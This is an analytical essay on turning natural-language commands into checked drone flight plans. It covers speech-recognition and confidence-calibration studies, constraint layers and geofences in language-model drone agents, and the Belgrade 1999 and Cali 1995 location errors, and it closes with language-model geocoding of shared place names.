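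Synthetic speech is more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how often one will fail. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) cloned 507 Turkish recordings with the XTTS-v2 engine. For estimating a recogniser's real error rate, the whole set of clones was only as informative as about 32 real recordings. Clones from another engine were so much easier to recognise that they matched only three. But 19 recognisers ranked in nearly the same order on the XTTS-v2 clones as on the real recordings. By analogy, the finding that correction helps is fairly solid, but the 70% figure could be well off in either direction.

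Real operators also hesitate and change their minds mid-sentence. Henry and colleagues recorded 29 pairs of French students, with one student guiding the other's drone by voice and giving commands such as "go left, no right". The system that transcribed the speech before interpreting it got 59% of all the commands right, even though it had only seven options to choose from and its recogniser got fewer than 7% of the words wrong. The student pilots also made mistakes, flying a different movement from the one they were told in 16.1% of the explicit commands.

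### Whether the software asks when it should

An error does little harm if the software asks about it first. This requires the confidence score to be lower for wrong interpretations than for right ones, and the language model generates that score for its own answer.

Small models are often bad at rating their own confidence. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B, which has four billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, of which 57% were right. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, its stated confidence scored 0.554 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while a measure taken from its internal probabilities scored 0.701. The model therefore had useful information that its stated confidence didn't include. Software that relied on such a model's stated confidence to decide whether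 to execute a command would execute nearly everything.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found much the same in eleven models on science and general-knowledge questions. Typical stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, regardless of the model's accuracy. Statistical calibration can set a better threshold for when to ask, but it can't help much if right and wrong answers get the same scores.

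*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) is more optimistic, but notes that researchers have hardly examined specialised domains. Drone commands might be easier in one respect, because "Drone tool, Sophie" is visibly garbled and a model could lower its confidence score. But if the recogniser writes "drone three" when the operator said "drone two", nothing in the text would lead the model to lower its score.

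The thresholds may also need to change with the conditions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a threshold meant to keep 95% of decisions correct, which worked on clean text but failed on text with typing errors. Similarly, a threshold that works in a quiet office could let through too many errors beside a running engine.

Judging by Ameri and colleagues' figures, their software seems to ask the operator for help too rarely. It did so at a rate of 0.091 without correction and 0.135 with it. If these are shares of all commands, both are below the 15% that named no drone, so the software did not ask about all of those. With correction, it still got the drone or the intent wrong in at least 29.5% of commands. Even if every request concerned one of these errors, the software would have got about 16% of all commands wrong without asking.

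The paper also reports a "catastrophic failure rate", which correction cut from 0.414 to 0.153 in noisy audio and from 0.320 to 0.074 in clean audio. Correction also reduced "spurious executions", which had rates of 0.222 in noisy audio and 0.134 in clean audio without it. It is unclear how catastrophic failures could be so common if critical commands always need confirmation. Perhaps the rate counts errors before anyone has had a chance to confirm, or perhaps the model often mistook critical commands for ordinary ones, which don't require confirmation. The paper doesn't explain which, and the difference matters because an operator could catch the first kind of error by saying no, but would not be asked about the second.

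## Turning a sentence into a checked flight plan: the PEACE drone agent

Even when a speech recogniser gets every word right, the text still has to become a plan that software can check and a drone can then carry out. Researchers worked on this problem long before today's language models. Roboticists let people speak freely and calculated the most likely meaning, while military researchers restricted what people could say.

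### Before language models

Around 2010, a group at MIT built software that followed ordinary spoken or typed directions. According to Robust Robotics' *Understanding Natural Language Commands*, the group applied it to a robotic wheelchair, a robotic forklift and a small drone.

*Natural Language Command of an Autonomous Micro-Air Vehicle*, by Huang, Tellex and colleagues, describes drone software that split each instruction into parts. "Fly up past the windows" contains a verb ("fly up"), a spatial relation ("past") and a landmark ("the windows"). The software had a map of the building on which the researchers had marked objects by hand. It estimated the probability that each stretch of a possible route fitted each part of the instruction, multiplied these probabilities, and chose the route with the highest product. Suppose one route scores 0.9 for "fly up", 0.6 for "past" and 0.5 for "the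 windows", and another scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.27 and 0.18, so the drone takes the first route. The software could not ask questions, so the drone would take the first route even if the products were 0.27 and 0.26.

Huang and colleagues collected 49 sets of directions from engineering students for filming seven hard-to-see objects, such as a wireless router high on a wall. For two students, 71% of the computed routes ended within 10 m of the right object, but for another student none did. The software did best with landmarks that appeared only once in the building, such as "butterfly sculpture". It could not use adjectives, so it treated "a large circular pillar" as just "pillar". The least successful student misspelled landmarks and wrote "right" for "left". "The compound north of the road" would also have been hard for the software, since most maps show more than one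 compound and more than one road.

The US Army sought to remove the ambiguity from the order itself. In *Extensible Battle Management Language (XBML)*, Hieb, Tolk and colleagues (2004) argue that machines can't use a commander's orders sent as free text, because the Army's working vocabulary has overlapping definitions and no clear grammar. Battle Management Language was meant to be an unambiguous language for commanding real troops, simulated troops and future robots. Its web version divides a mission into who, what, where, when and why, and takes the permitted terms from military doctrine. An early prototype handled a real brigade order from the Army's National Training Center.

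If the "where" field accepts only a position or a named area, an officer can't enter "the compound north of the road" and has to do the grounding personally, by finding the compound on a map. The officer may still pick the wrong compound, but will know which one they picked. The disadvantage is that officers have to learn the language and fill in the fields.

Language models make it possible to combine the two approaches, so that the operator speaks freely and the software writes the restricted version.

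### How the agent builds a plan

*PEACE* (planner-executor agent with constraint enforcement), from a team led by researchers at the University of Bern, describes a drone agent. Its planner is an off-the-shelf language model with a fixed menu of tools, such as taking off or moving forward. When the operator enters a command, the software adds the drone's current state and a list of the objects its camera has detected, with their positions. The model replies once, with a short explanation and an ordered list of tool calls, which is the typed plan.

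Many other agents call the model again after every action, which makes them slower and gives the model a new chance to invent a command each time. The Bern design leaves the model out while the drone is flying, but the drone acts on the scene as it was when the model wrote the plan. If the operator asks for a car and the car drives off, the plan changes only if a tool call fails.

A separate layer of ordinary code checks each movement command before it reaches the autopilot. It enforces a permitted altitude range and a geofence around the takeoff point. Because both checks are simple geometry, engineers can test the layer without the language model.

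One of the team's own examples is "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters". Suppose the permitted altitudes run from 2 to 50 m and the geofence is 100 m from the takeoff point:

1. The software sends the model the command and the drone's state, which shows it on the ground.
2. The model returns two calls, `takeoff(5)` and `forward(3)`.
3. The constraint layer finds that 5 m is inside the altitude band and that moving 3 m forward keeps the drone inside the geofence.
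4. The executor, the program that runs the plan, sends the first call and then the second.
5. If a call fails, perhaps because the motors don't start, the executor asks the model for a new plan based on the drone's current state. It can do this only a limited number of times.
6. A log keeps the explanation, the plan, the result of each step and the final state.

Both numbers in the sentence go straight into the plan, but "forward" is less clear. The tool presumably means the direction the drone's nose points, so an operator standing in front of the drone who means "away from me" will see it fly towards them. The constraint layer would accept either direction, and it would also accept some wrong numbers. If the operator says "to five" and the recogniser writes "two five", which is how pilots say 25, the drone climbs to 25 m.

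### The trial

The researchers wrote 108 commands and tried them in a flight simulator. They report eight categories of command but list nine, from taking off and landing to deliberate attempts to break the safety limits. They describe the results without giving success rates, so the trial shows which kinds of command cause trouble but not how often.

Commands with stated numbers, such as "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3", produced the most reliable plans, because each number corresponds to one value in a tool call. The model also broke shapes into waypoints correctly when the operator gave the shape and its side length. These results are encouraging, but an operator who gives coordinates has already done the grounding, as an officer does when filling in a Battle Management Language order.

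Commands that named objects depended on the detector, the software that finds objects in camera images. In simulation, these commands could name only five kinds of object: people, cars, benches, traffic lights and fire hydrants. The planner avoided acting on a detection if the drone couldn't reliably measure the distance to the object. This is sensible, but after many uncertain detections in a row, the agent's search plans became useless. In commands with several steps, one unnoticed failure could spoil all the later steps.

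### Right place, wrong side of the fence

A geofence check catches a drone that is about to leave the permitted area, but it can't identify which of several places inside that area the operator meant. It can even bias the choice toward the wrong one.

On the invented map from the first section, a takeoff point in the middle, at (1,000, 1,000), would be 300 m from compound C, about 447 m from A and about 806 m from B. A geofence 500 m around that point would include A and C but not B. If the operator means B, a plan to fly to A or C would pass the check, and the correct plan would fail.

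The agent then reports the failure to the planner, which tries again. With B out of bounds, the model may well choose A, and the second plan passes. Asking the operator after a geofence failure would be safer, at least when the command describes a place instead of giving its coordinates.

### Changing a value or rejecting it

The Bern researchers describe two different responses to an altitude outside the limits. In their account of the design, the layer "clamps" the altitude to the nearest permitted value, but in their account of the trial, it rejects the command.

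Clamping an out-of-range value and rejecting it can have very different results. Suppose an operator who thinks in feet says "climb to 100", meaning about 30 m, but the tool works in metres and the limit is 50 m. If the layer clamps the value, the drone climbs to 50 m, a height nobody asked for. If the layer rejects it with the message "100 m is above the 50 m limit", the operator sees that the number was treated as metres.

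Clamping may be better than rejecting the command. An operator who asks for 55 m would probably rather have the drone at 50 m than on the ground, and a rejection can cause delays in an emergency. But this only works if the screen shows both the requested and actual altitudes. Otherwise the operator will still think the drone is at 55 m.

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, software that connects language models to common autopilots. It rejects any command with an altitude, speed or position outside its limits, states the rule and suggests a fix. In 110 simulated trials, language models were asked to fly a drone 50 km north, far beyond the geofence, and no aircraft left the permitted zone. Ramos Silva and Burke write that the server can refuse an unsafe command but "cannot guarantee the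 commander's intent".

They found a related problem in their own code, which five times turned "20 m above home" into an order to fly underground. Software can measure altitude from sea level, from the takeoff point, or along an axis that points down. If home is 150 m above sea level and the autopilot takes 20 m as a height above sea level, the target is 130 m underground. On an axis that points down, +20 means 20 m below the starting point.

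A bounds check that accounts for ground height can easily catch an underground target, but smaller errors are harder to catch. If home is 10 m above sea level, the same mistake puts the drone 10 m above home instead of 20 m. Both heights are within most limits, and the drone may hit a tree the operator expected it to clear.

Flaws in the autopilot can also invalidate a correct check. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes several in open-source autopilots. In one case, a drone continued a mission after a new safety rule had made it invalid. In another, the operator moved the home position into a no-fly zone, and the drone later tried to return there. PX4, the autopilot in the Bern simulations, evaluated waypoints incorrectly when the home altitude changed during a mission, because part of the software still used the old altitude. Checking a plan once before takeoff is therefore not enough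 if somebody can change the limits or the home position afterwards.

### Programs that are valid but wrong

Other researchers check the form of the whole plan. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses a language model to turn commands for a robot swarm into behaviour trees, small programs that arrange actions and conditions into sequences and fallbacks. A parser then rejects any tree that has faulty syntax, lacks a required part, or uses an action that is not on a whitelist. A filter screens each command for safety before it reaches the model.

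They tested Falcon3, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 50 commands before and after training it on 2,063 synthetic examples, and varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the tree's text matches a reference tree.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Similarity after training |
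|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 0.663 |
| One | 86% | 92% | 0.805 |
| Two | 94% | 98% | 0.777 |

Training helped most when the prompt contained no examples, but the parser still rejected 28% of the resulting trees. The parser is worth keeping because the robots could not have run the rejected trees properly.

Parser acceptance is weaker evidence that a tree does what the operator asked. With two examples instead of one, the parser accepted more trees, but those trees were slightly less similar to the reference trees. Similarity is also a rough measure, because different trees can produce the same behaviour. One of the test commands tells the robots to wander until they detect a target, approach it and turn red to signal success. A tree that turned them red before they approached would use only permitted actions but would not follow the command. Majeed and Majid recognise this limit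 and propose to check later whether a tree satisfies the user's intent.

### A deadline that moves

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* reports a stricter test of translation. The researchers compared each formula with a correct one and counted any difference in meaning or timing as an error. A 30-second deadline where the operator said 20 would therefore fail, although a parser would accept it. Their small model, with half a billion parameters, matched the correct formula for 98.0% of 4,000 test sentences, against 45.2% for the same model without special training.

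The translation doesn't include grounding, though. The flight examples refer to places already on the map, such as "the goal region" or "three rescue areas". A correct formula for "watch the compound" would require the drone to reach the region called "compound", but something else would have to identify which compound that is.

The formula can be used to check whether the drone can do what the operator asked. In one simulated example, the operator tells the drone to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 20 seconds. The drone has a top speed of 5 m/s and can accelerate by at most 1 m/s every second. From a standing start, it needs 5 seconds and 12.5 m to reach full speed, then covers another 75 m in the remaining 15 seconds, for a total of 87.5 m. The route around the obstacle is longer than that, so no valid plan exists.

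The software then repairs the formula. A solver identifies the requirements that conflict, and the language model chooses whether to relax the time or the place. The solver calculates how much to relax it, but never relaxes safety rules such as avoiding the obstacle. In this example, the software extended the deadline from 20 to 30 seconds, and the drone reached the goal.

Here too, the drone flies a plan that differs from the operator's command. This repair is more careful than clamping because the software uses the operator's original words to decide what to change and changes only what it must. But it runs automatically, and the right change depends on why the operator set the deadline. Taking 30 seconds is fine if the operator just wanted the job done quickly. If a train passes the goal after 20 seconds, however, the operator would rather have a picture from further away, which the software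 could have arranged by relaxing the location requirement instead.

The researchers note that a request may also seem impossible because the software misunderstood it. If the software confused two compounds and the wrong one is too far away, extending the deadline makes the wrong plan possible. Since the software has already found the conflict, it could easily ask, "I can't get there in 20 seconds. Is 30 all right?" The operator could answer without reading any logic.

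### One sentence, different plans

A valid plan can also differ from one run to the next. *TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025) uses two language models to command several drones. One turns the operator's request into a plan, and the other assigns actions to the drones, using their latest positions every few tens of seconds. This lets the system react when a drone fails, which a single plan written in advance can't do.

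The researchers ran the demonstration ten times with three real drones in an indoor arena, using a miniature map and a lost dog to find. The first request, to find the dog, led to the same behaviour every time. Responses to the second, to keep monitoring the dog and notify its owner, varied. Sometimes the system used two drones to watch the dog and sent the third to the owner's villa. In the run the researchers describe in detail, it gave the new task to a drone that was farther away, while in others it chose the closest.

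The operator had not said which drone to use or how many, so all of these plans fit the request and would pass a type check. But an operator who has seen the system send the nearest drone several times may start to rely on that choice. Nazzari and colleagues found that more specific instructions made the behaviour more predictable. Software could also generate the plan several times and show the operator any value that changes, since the command probably left that value open. This would miss an open value that the model fills in the same way every time.

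*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the work to the pilot. Its language model only extracts information from the request, and conventional algorithms plan the flight. For "I would like to check all forests near Purdue University within 5 km", the model extracts the university, the word "forests" and a radius of 5,000 m, and a map service finds the forests. A pilot who leaves out the number of available drones can add it in the next message.

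The pilot then approves the text plan, the route between the forests and the detailed flight path in turn before uploading anything. A pilot who knows the area could notice that a forest is missing from the map, an error that altitude and geofence checks would not catch. Three approvals are reasonable for the group's real aircraft, which weighs up to 510 kg and flies for hours, but for a command like "move forward 3 meters" they would take longer than the flight.

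## Names resolved to the wrong place: Belgrade 1999 and Cali 1995

A pilot who approves a route on a map, as in Yuan and colleagues' system, will reject a wrong location only if they notice it is wrong. In two accidents in the 1990s, people accepted coordinates for a different place from the one they intended. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because, according to the US government, an intelligence officer had worked out the wrong position for a street address. In December 1995 American Airlines flight 965 turned towards a radio beacon near Bogotá because one of the pilots had typed the letter that the chart gave for a beacon near Cali.

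### An address that was on no map

In March 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the CIA began considering the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement as a target. Its officers had the correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but the air force needed coordinates. The CIA's director told Congress that the officer who looked for the building had three maps: two commercial ones from 1989 and 1996 and a US government one from 1997 (Tenet, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). None of them showed the directorate. The government map also had no street numbers (U.S. Department of Defense, *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

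The officer therefore estimated the position from other addresses. Pickering (1999) explained the method to the Chinese government in *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17*. The officer marked three buildings with known addresses (two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party headquarters), all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer then drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there matched those on the streets where the lines began.

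Suppose two streets run north side by side. On the first, number 2 stands 50 m from the southern end, so the officer draws a line straight across and marks number 2 on the second street. If the second street's numbers start 300 m further north, the real number 2 is 300 m from the mark. The method also fails if the numbers run the other way, or if odd and even numbers are on opposite sides from the first street. Pickering says that several of these assumptions were wrong in Belgrade, but does not say which.

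The US Army teaches this kind of technique for finding distant points on the ground, where an error of 300 m matters less because a soldier who walks to roughly the right spot can read the house numbers. The officer's estimate was about 300 m out and fell on the Chinese embassy, which had moved there from Old Belgrade in 1996 but appeared on the 1997 map as an unnamed building. The attack on 7 May killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff.

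### Why the later checks passed

The estimate went through several reviews at the CIA, the US European Command and the Pentagon. Reviewers made real checks each time, but none of those checks could have shown that the directorate was in a different building.

| Check | What the reviewers examined | Why the wrong building passed |
|---|---|---|
| Three CIA meetings | The proposal to attack the directorate | Nobody explained or asked how the officer had found the building |
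| Military value | Whether the directorate was a legitimate target | The question was about the organisation, not the building |
| Database check | Whether the coordinates matched the database | An analyst had put the same location into the database |
| No-strike check | Whether any protected site was nearby | The databases had the embassy at its old address, four miles away |
| Satellite pictures | What the building and its surroundings looked like | It could have been an office headquarters, and no flag or seal was visible |

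The database check, which Tenet calls "circular," compared a value with a copy of itself. The reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had entered, so the two would agree whether the location was right or wrong.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the estimated location has a 70% chance of being right. A check that every location passes leaves the chance at 70%, however many times someone repeats it. Now suppose an independent check, such as asking a diplomat who has lived in Belgrade, passes 95% of right locations and 10% of wrong ones. The chance that a location is right and passes is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. A location that passes therefore has a 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.03), or about 96%, chance of being right.

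The no-strike check shared a source of error with the target data, though it was not circular in the same way. Pickering says that the two sets of databases "were not independently constructed", so the embassy's old address appeared in both. An up-to-date list would have exposed the error only because the estimated location happened to be an embassy. If the estimate had fallen on an ordinary office block, checking the list would not have revealed the mistake.

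Each stage also relied on the others. At the Pentagon's briefing, one official said that the extrapolation was "less than precise" and that this was why the system had multiple checks. According to Tenet, the reviewers at the European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate because the file contained no warning that it might be wrong. He told the committee that he would have approved the file himself, and that everybody had assumed somebody else would validate it.

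In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia*, Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre (1999) testified that reviewers did not normally question how an analyst had found a location. He believed senior officers would have questioned the method in this case if the file had described it.

### The officer who doubted the location

One CIA officer did doubt it. His job had nothing to do with choosing targets, but he heard of the proposal by chance and remembered reading, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. According to Tenet, the officer did not yet know the building was on the list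 for attack.

He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the attack was planned for that night. He could not reach the first officer in Naples, so he spoke to another, who told him the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The people in Europe say they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Tenet adds that recollections of the call differ.

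The officer's warning was ambiguous. "That may not be the headquarters" could mean that the directorate used the building for something else, or that the building had nothing to do with the directorate. The listeners took it the first way, which gave them no reason to stop. Asking whose building it was might have cleared this up, although the officer did not know and never suspected an embassy. Hamre told the hearing that the headquarters in Europe had the authority to call off an attack, but that nobody there felt they had been given grounds to use it.

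### Whether it was an accident

China rejected this explanation. According to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*, China said the United States must have known where the embassy was, and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. Pickering's own account gives China's position some support, since he acknowledges that the address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list, and that many American officials knew it.

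In October 1999 *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy, 1999), an article in the British newspaper the *Observer*, reported that NATO had detected the embassy transmitting Yugoslav army signals and had then taken it off the list of prohibited targets. The article relied on unnamed military and intelligence sources, including a flight controller in Naples and an intelligence officer who monitored Yugoslav radio from Macedonia. *New York Times on Chinese Embassy Bombing*, by the American media watchdog FAIR, adds that one source was a four-star NATO general. The *New York Times* could not find sources to confirm the story, and its foreign editor called the article "not terribly well-sourced", as *In These Times* reported.

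The American case rests on an internal investigation. Hamre told Congress that he had read thousands of pages and interviewed dozens of people without finding any sign that anyone knew the building was an embassy. Staff of the House intelligence committee also reviewed the original targeting documents. Pickering adds that Washington had a motive not to bomb the embassy, because it needed China's support in the UN Security Council to end the war. The weakness of this case is that nearly all the evidence comes from the government that dropped the bombs, and much of it is secret.

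The *Observer* reported that somebody removed the embassy from the list, but according to the American account it was on the list the whole time, at the wrong address. A dated copy of the list would show which is true.

An accident seems more likely. The American account describes specific mistakes that embarrass the agencies concerned, and the Chinese point that "everyone" knew the address is compatible with nobody having entered it in a database. William Arkin, a former Army intelligence officer who studied the bombing sites, also concluded that the *Observer* was wrong, according to Salon (2000), despite strongly criticising the campaign in a report for Human Rights Watch. But if the *Observer* was right, the story of the estimated address was a cover, and the Belgrade bombing is not evidence of how people turn names into coordinates. There is no comparable dispute about the Cali accident,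 where investigators recovered the flight computer's memory from the wreckage.

### The letter R

On the night of 20 December 1995, flight 965 was descending towards Cali from the north, along a valley between two mountain ranges. The controller, who had no radar, offered the crew a straight-in landing on runway 19 instead of the approach they had prepared. They were running late and accepted, which left them little time to study the new chart. The new approach led past a radio beacon at Tulua and then to another called Rozo, 2.6 miles from the runway. The chart labelled Rozo with the letter "R".

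Aeronautica Civil's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (1996), the Colombian accident report, concludes that one of the pilots typed "R" into the flight management computer, which can steer the aircraft along a stored route. It does not establish which pilot. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, the computer listed twelve beacons with that identifier and their coordinates, nearest first. Romeo, in Bogotá, was at the top, and Rozo was not on the list.

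Typing "R" selected Romeo instead of Rozo because the database could not list both beacons under the same letter. The Colombian government had given both the identifier R, and the database's usual key, the identifier plus a country code, had to be unique. Jeppesen Sanderson, the company that compiled the data, gave the letter to Romeo, near Bogotá, because Bogotá was the larger city, and filed Rozo under its full name. Pilots could call up Rozo only by typing "ROZO". Jeppesen's paper chart still showed Rozo as "R", and Aeronautica Civil found that the crew did not know of the difference.

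Listing the nearest beacon first was a sensible rule. By the coordinates in the accident report, Rozo was about 31 nautical miles from Tulua and Romeo about 132, so a complete list would have had Rozo at the top. The rule failed because the naming convention had left Rozo off the list. Aeronautica Civil calls the choice of the first beacon "a logical assumption by the pilot".

The computer displayed its interpretation before acting on it. In the simulator, entering "R" drew a white dashed line running east-northeast off the edge of the map, while the runway was to the south. When the tester pressed "execute", the line turned solid magenta and the aircraft began to turn. American Airlines required its pilots to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a change. This crew did neither, which Aeronautica Civil attributes mainly to self-imposed time pressure.

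*Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two clues available to the pilots: the coordinates, which were slow and difficult for a busy crew to check, and the line on the map, which was easier to use. The radio would not have helped them tell the beacons apart, because both transmitted the same Morse letter on 274 kilohertz.

The aircraft turned left for 98 seconds, descending throughout. About a minute into the turn, the first officer asked, "Uh, where are we?" The crew then turned right to get back to the runway's centreline, but the aircraft was east of the valley route and a mountain was in the way. It struck a ridge at about 8,900 feet, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

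### A read-back that added a word

Misunderstandings over two other names had already confused the crew. The controller had cleared the flight "to Cali VOR", another radio beacon, and asked for a report at Tulua. The captain read this back as "cleared direct to Cali VOR" and said he would report at Tulua, and the controller replied, "Affirmative." The controller still expected the flight to pass through Tulua, but the captain entered a direct course to Cali, and the computer removed every point in between from the display, including Tulua. The crew flew past Tulua without noticing and later searched for it in the computer.

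The captain's mistake appeared in his read-back as a single added word, and his promise to report Tulua made the read-back sound right. A list of the remaining points on the route would have exposed the misunderstanding, since Tulua would have been missing.

The other confusing name was "Rozo One", the arrival route that began at Tulua and ended at Rozo. The NTSB notes that such routes normally take the name of their first point, so the crew may have thought this one began at Rozo. Shortly before the wrong turn, the captain asked to "go direct to Rozo and then do the Rozo arrival", and the controller answered "affirmative". Taken literally, the request meant flying almost to the runway, then going back to Tulua to fly the route.

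The Cali controller later told investigators that the pilots' request had made little sense to him. His English was limited outside standard aviation phrases, and he said he would have asked more questions if the pilots had spoken Spanish. A person who notices an odd request is therefore a safeguard only if they are able to question it.

### How much the name explains

Aeronautica Civil's four probable causes all concern the crew, including their poor preparation and their failure to abandon the approach when they became confused. It lists the mismatch between chart and computer only as a contributing factor. This is reasonable, because typing "R" did not cause the crash by itself. The crew could still have climbed, used the charts, or followed the airline's rule and noticed the line leading off the map.

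Blaming the crew, however, does little to prevent the next mistake. The airline already had a verification rule and had trained pilots on a similar accident in Nepal. Aeronautica Civil itself concludes that telling crews about the hazards of automation "is insufficient". The NTSB found 28 beacons outside the United States identified only as "R", so other pilots could make the same error. Both bodies recommended making the computer's names match the charts, which would remove this source of error even for tired and busy crews. The NTSB also asked pilots to verify the identity and coordinates of every point, which is sound but much the same as the rule this crew had skipped.

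### What the coordinates left out

In Belgrade, the maps had no entry for the address, so the location used was an estimate. In Cali, the database had entries for both beacons, but looking up the name on the chart returned only the wrong one. A language model or geocoder can have either problem, and current software has its own ways of ranking places that share a name.

The two cases involved different kinds of uncertainty. The Belgrade officer was looking for the right building but had only an approximate position for it, which should have been recorded as a point with a margin of error. A circle with a radius of 300 m covers about 28 hectares, and anyone who drew one on a satellite picture of a city would have seen that it contained more than one building. In Cali, the position was accurate. Investigators found that the computer's coordinates for Romeo were within 0.1 mile of the published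 ones, so a margin of error would have been tiny and would have reassured the crew. They needed to see the beacon's full name and distance beside the letter, such as "Romeo, Bogotá, 132 miles".

Coordinates alone don't show whether a position was estimated or whether the name could have referred to another place. The estimate in Belgrade looked the same on the target sheet as a surveyed position would have, and the aircraft approaching Cali flew toward Romeo as precisely as it would have flown toward Rozo. Software that writes a tasking could store the original words, the method, the margin of error and the rejected candidates with the coordinates, using almost no extra storage.

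Somebody has to read these notes and act on them, which takes time. Hamre proposed recording the method in the file and setting a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for oil refineries, which are easy to recognise from above. Tenet wanted people who knew the city to sign off on each location. Hamre replied that in the 1991 Gulf War the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night, too many for that kind of review. He added that Belgrade was the only case among some 900 targets in which the planners had put the right organisation in the wrong building. At that rate, reviewers who examined every location equally closely would find almost nothing for weeks and would probably start to skim. They could use a margin of error or a second candidate to decide which few locations to look at first.

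## Language models that turn place descriptions into coordinates

Geocoding software does in seconds what the Belgrade officer did by hand, starting from words and ending with a position. Suppose an operator asks for a picture of "the bridge 500 m east of Newport". The software works through five steps:

1. It finds the place words. "Newport" is a name, "500 m east of" is an offset (a distance and direction from the named place), and "the bridge" is the thing to photograph.
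2. It looks up "Newport" in a gazetteer and collects every matching entry. There are Newports in Wales, Rhode Island and Oregon, among others.
3. It ranks these candidates, perhaps by the rest of the message, the size of each town or its distance from the operator.
4. It takes the coordinates of the top candidate and moves them 500 m east.
5. It returns a point, or an area such as a circle or a rectangle.

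The fourth step, converting metres to degrees, is simple arithmetic, but the conversion differs for latitude and longitude. A degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, while a degree of longitude shrinks towards the poles. At 45 degrees north it is 111 × cos 45°, or about 78.5 km, so moving 500 m east means adding 0.5 / 78.5 = 0.0064 degrees. A program that used 111 km for both would add 0.0045 degrees and stop 146 m short. A camera view 170 m wide, centred on that point, would not include the bridge.

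The second step fails if the gazetteer lacks the name. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,746 descriptions of where collectors had found plants in New Zealand. The researchers could not find 520 of the place names in any of three gazetteers. Some of these were misspellings or not names at all, such as "Airport" in "near Airport". After checking 50 by hand, the researchers estimated that about 60% of the 520 really were missing, which would affect roughly 2% of the descriptions. The missing places included a school, a tearoom and a microwave station, which are landmarks people readily use when giving directions. New Zealand is well mapped, so the share is probably higher in many other countries.

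### How often places share a name

Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, found that 8,745 of the 51,249 names in a worldwide list (17%) belonged to more than one place. In the United States, 1,779 of 3,200 names (56%) were shared by places within the country, so adding "USA" to a request would often leave more than one candidate. The share was 21% for the Philippines and 9% for Brazil.

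The list contains only seas, continents and administrative units, such as countries, provinces and counties. It leaves out villages, roads, hills and airfields. Many of these share a name with other places, and an operator is more likely to mention them than a county. The 17% is therefore probably too low for the names in drone commands, although knowing that an operator is working in one valley rules out most of the duplicates.

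Horde-Vo and colleagues also tested whether software could do without a gazetteer's structure. They used text encoders, small models that turn a passage into a list of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. The encoder compared a news passage with a description of every place in the gazetteer and chose the most similar. For a query about Australia, one encoder ranked both Nelson, New Zealand, and Austria above New South Wales.

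The researchers then made the program narrow its search in stages, from continent to country to province to city. On news about epidemics, this raised the best encoder's accuracy in choosing the country from 70% to 90%, but the share of answers within 161 km of the right point rose only from 53% to 56%. On a set of local newspaper articles, that share fell from 47% to 36%. Part of this comes from the scoring, which measures from the centre of a unit that may be very large. But getting the country right is also much easier than getting the place right.

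### Ranking by population

When several places share a name, many programs pick the one with the largest population, which is a sensible rule for world news. If reporters mean the large Newport 95% of the time, a program that always picks it will be right that often without reading the article. But if an operator just outside the small Newport uses the name to mean that town, the program will pick the wrong one every time.

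*RACCOON* (Lin, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a geocoder for news articles that combines this rule with a language model. The model first guesses the country for each place name. The program then searches GeoNames, a large free gazetteer, sorts the matches by population and keeps the top 20. The model reads the article and the 20 candidates and returns coordinates. If the right place is too small to make the top 20, the program doesn't pass it to the model.

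This seems to have happened with local US newspapers. Results on those articles improved slightly when the researchers removed the sorting. With Google's Gemini as the model, the average error fell from 251 km to 238 km. Lin and colleagues found that the program tended to overlook small places with common words such as "North" in their names.

On the local articles, when the model was asked for coordinates without a gazetteer, 90% of its answers were within 161 km of the true location, against 85% for the full system. This comparison favors the plain model, which answered for only 2,964 place names while the full system answered for 4,439, and the names it skipped were probably harder. Still, the plain model's errors were smaller on average. A wrong candidate list can put the full system's answer on another continent, while a model working from memory usually picks a place in the right region.

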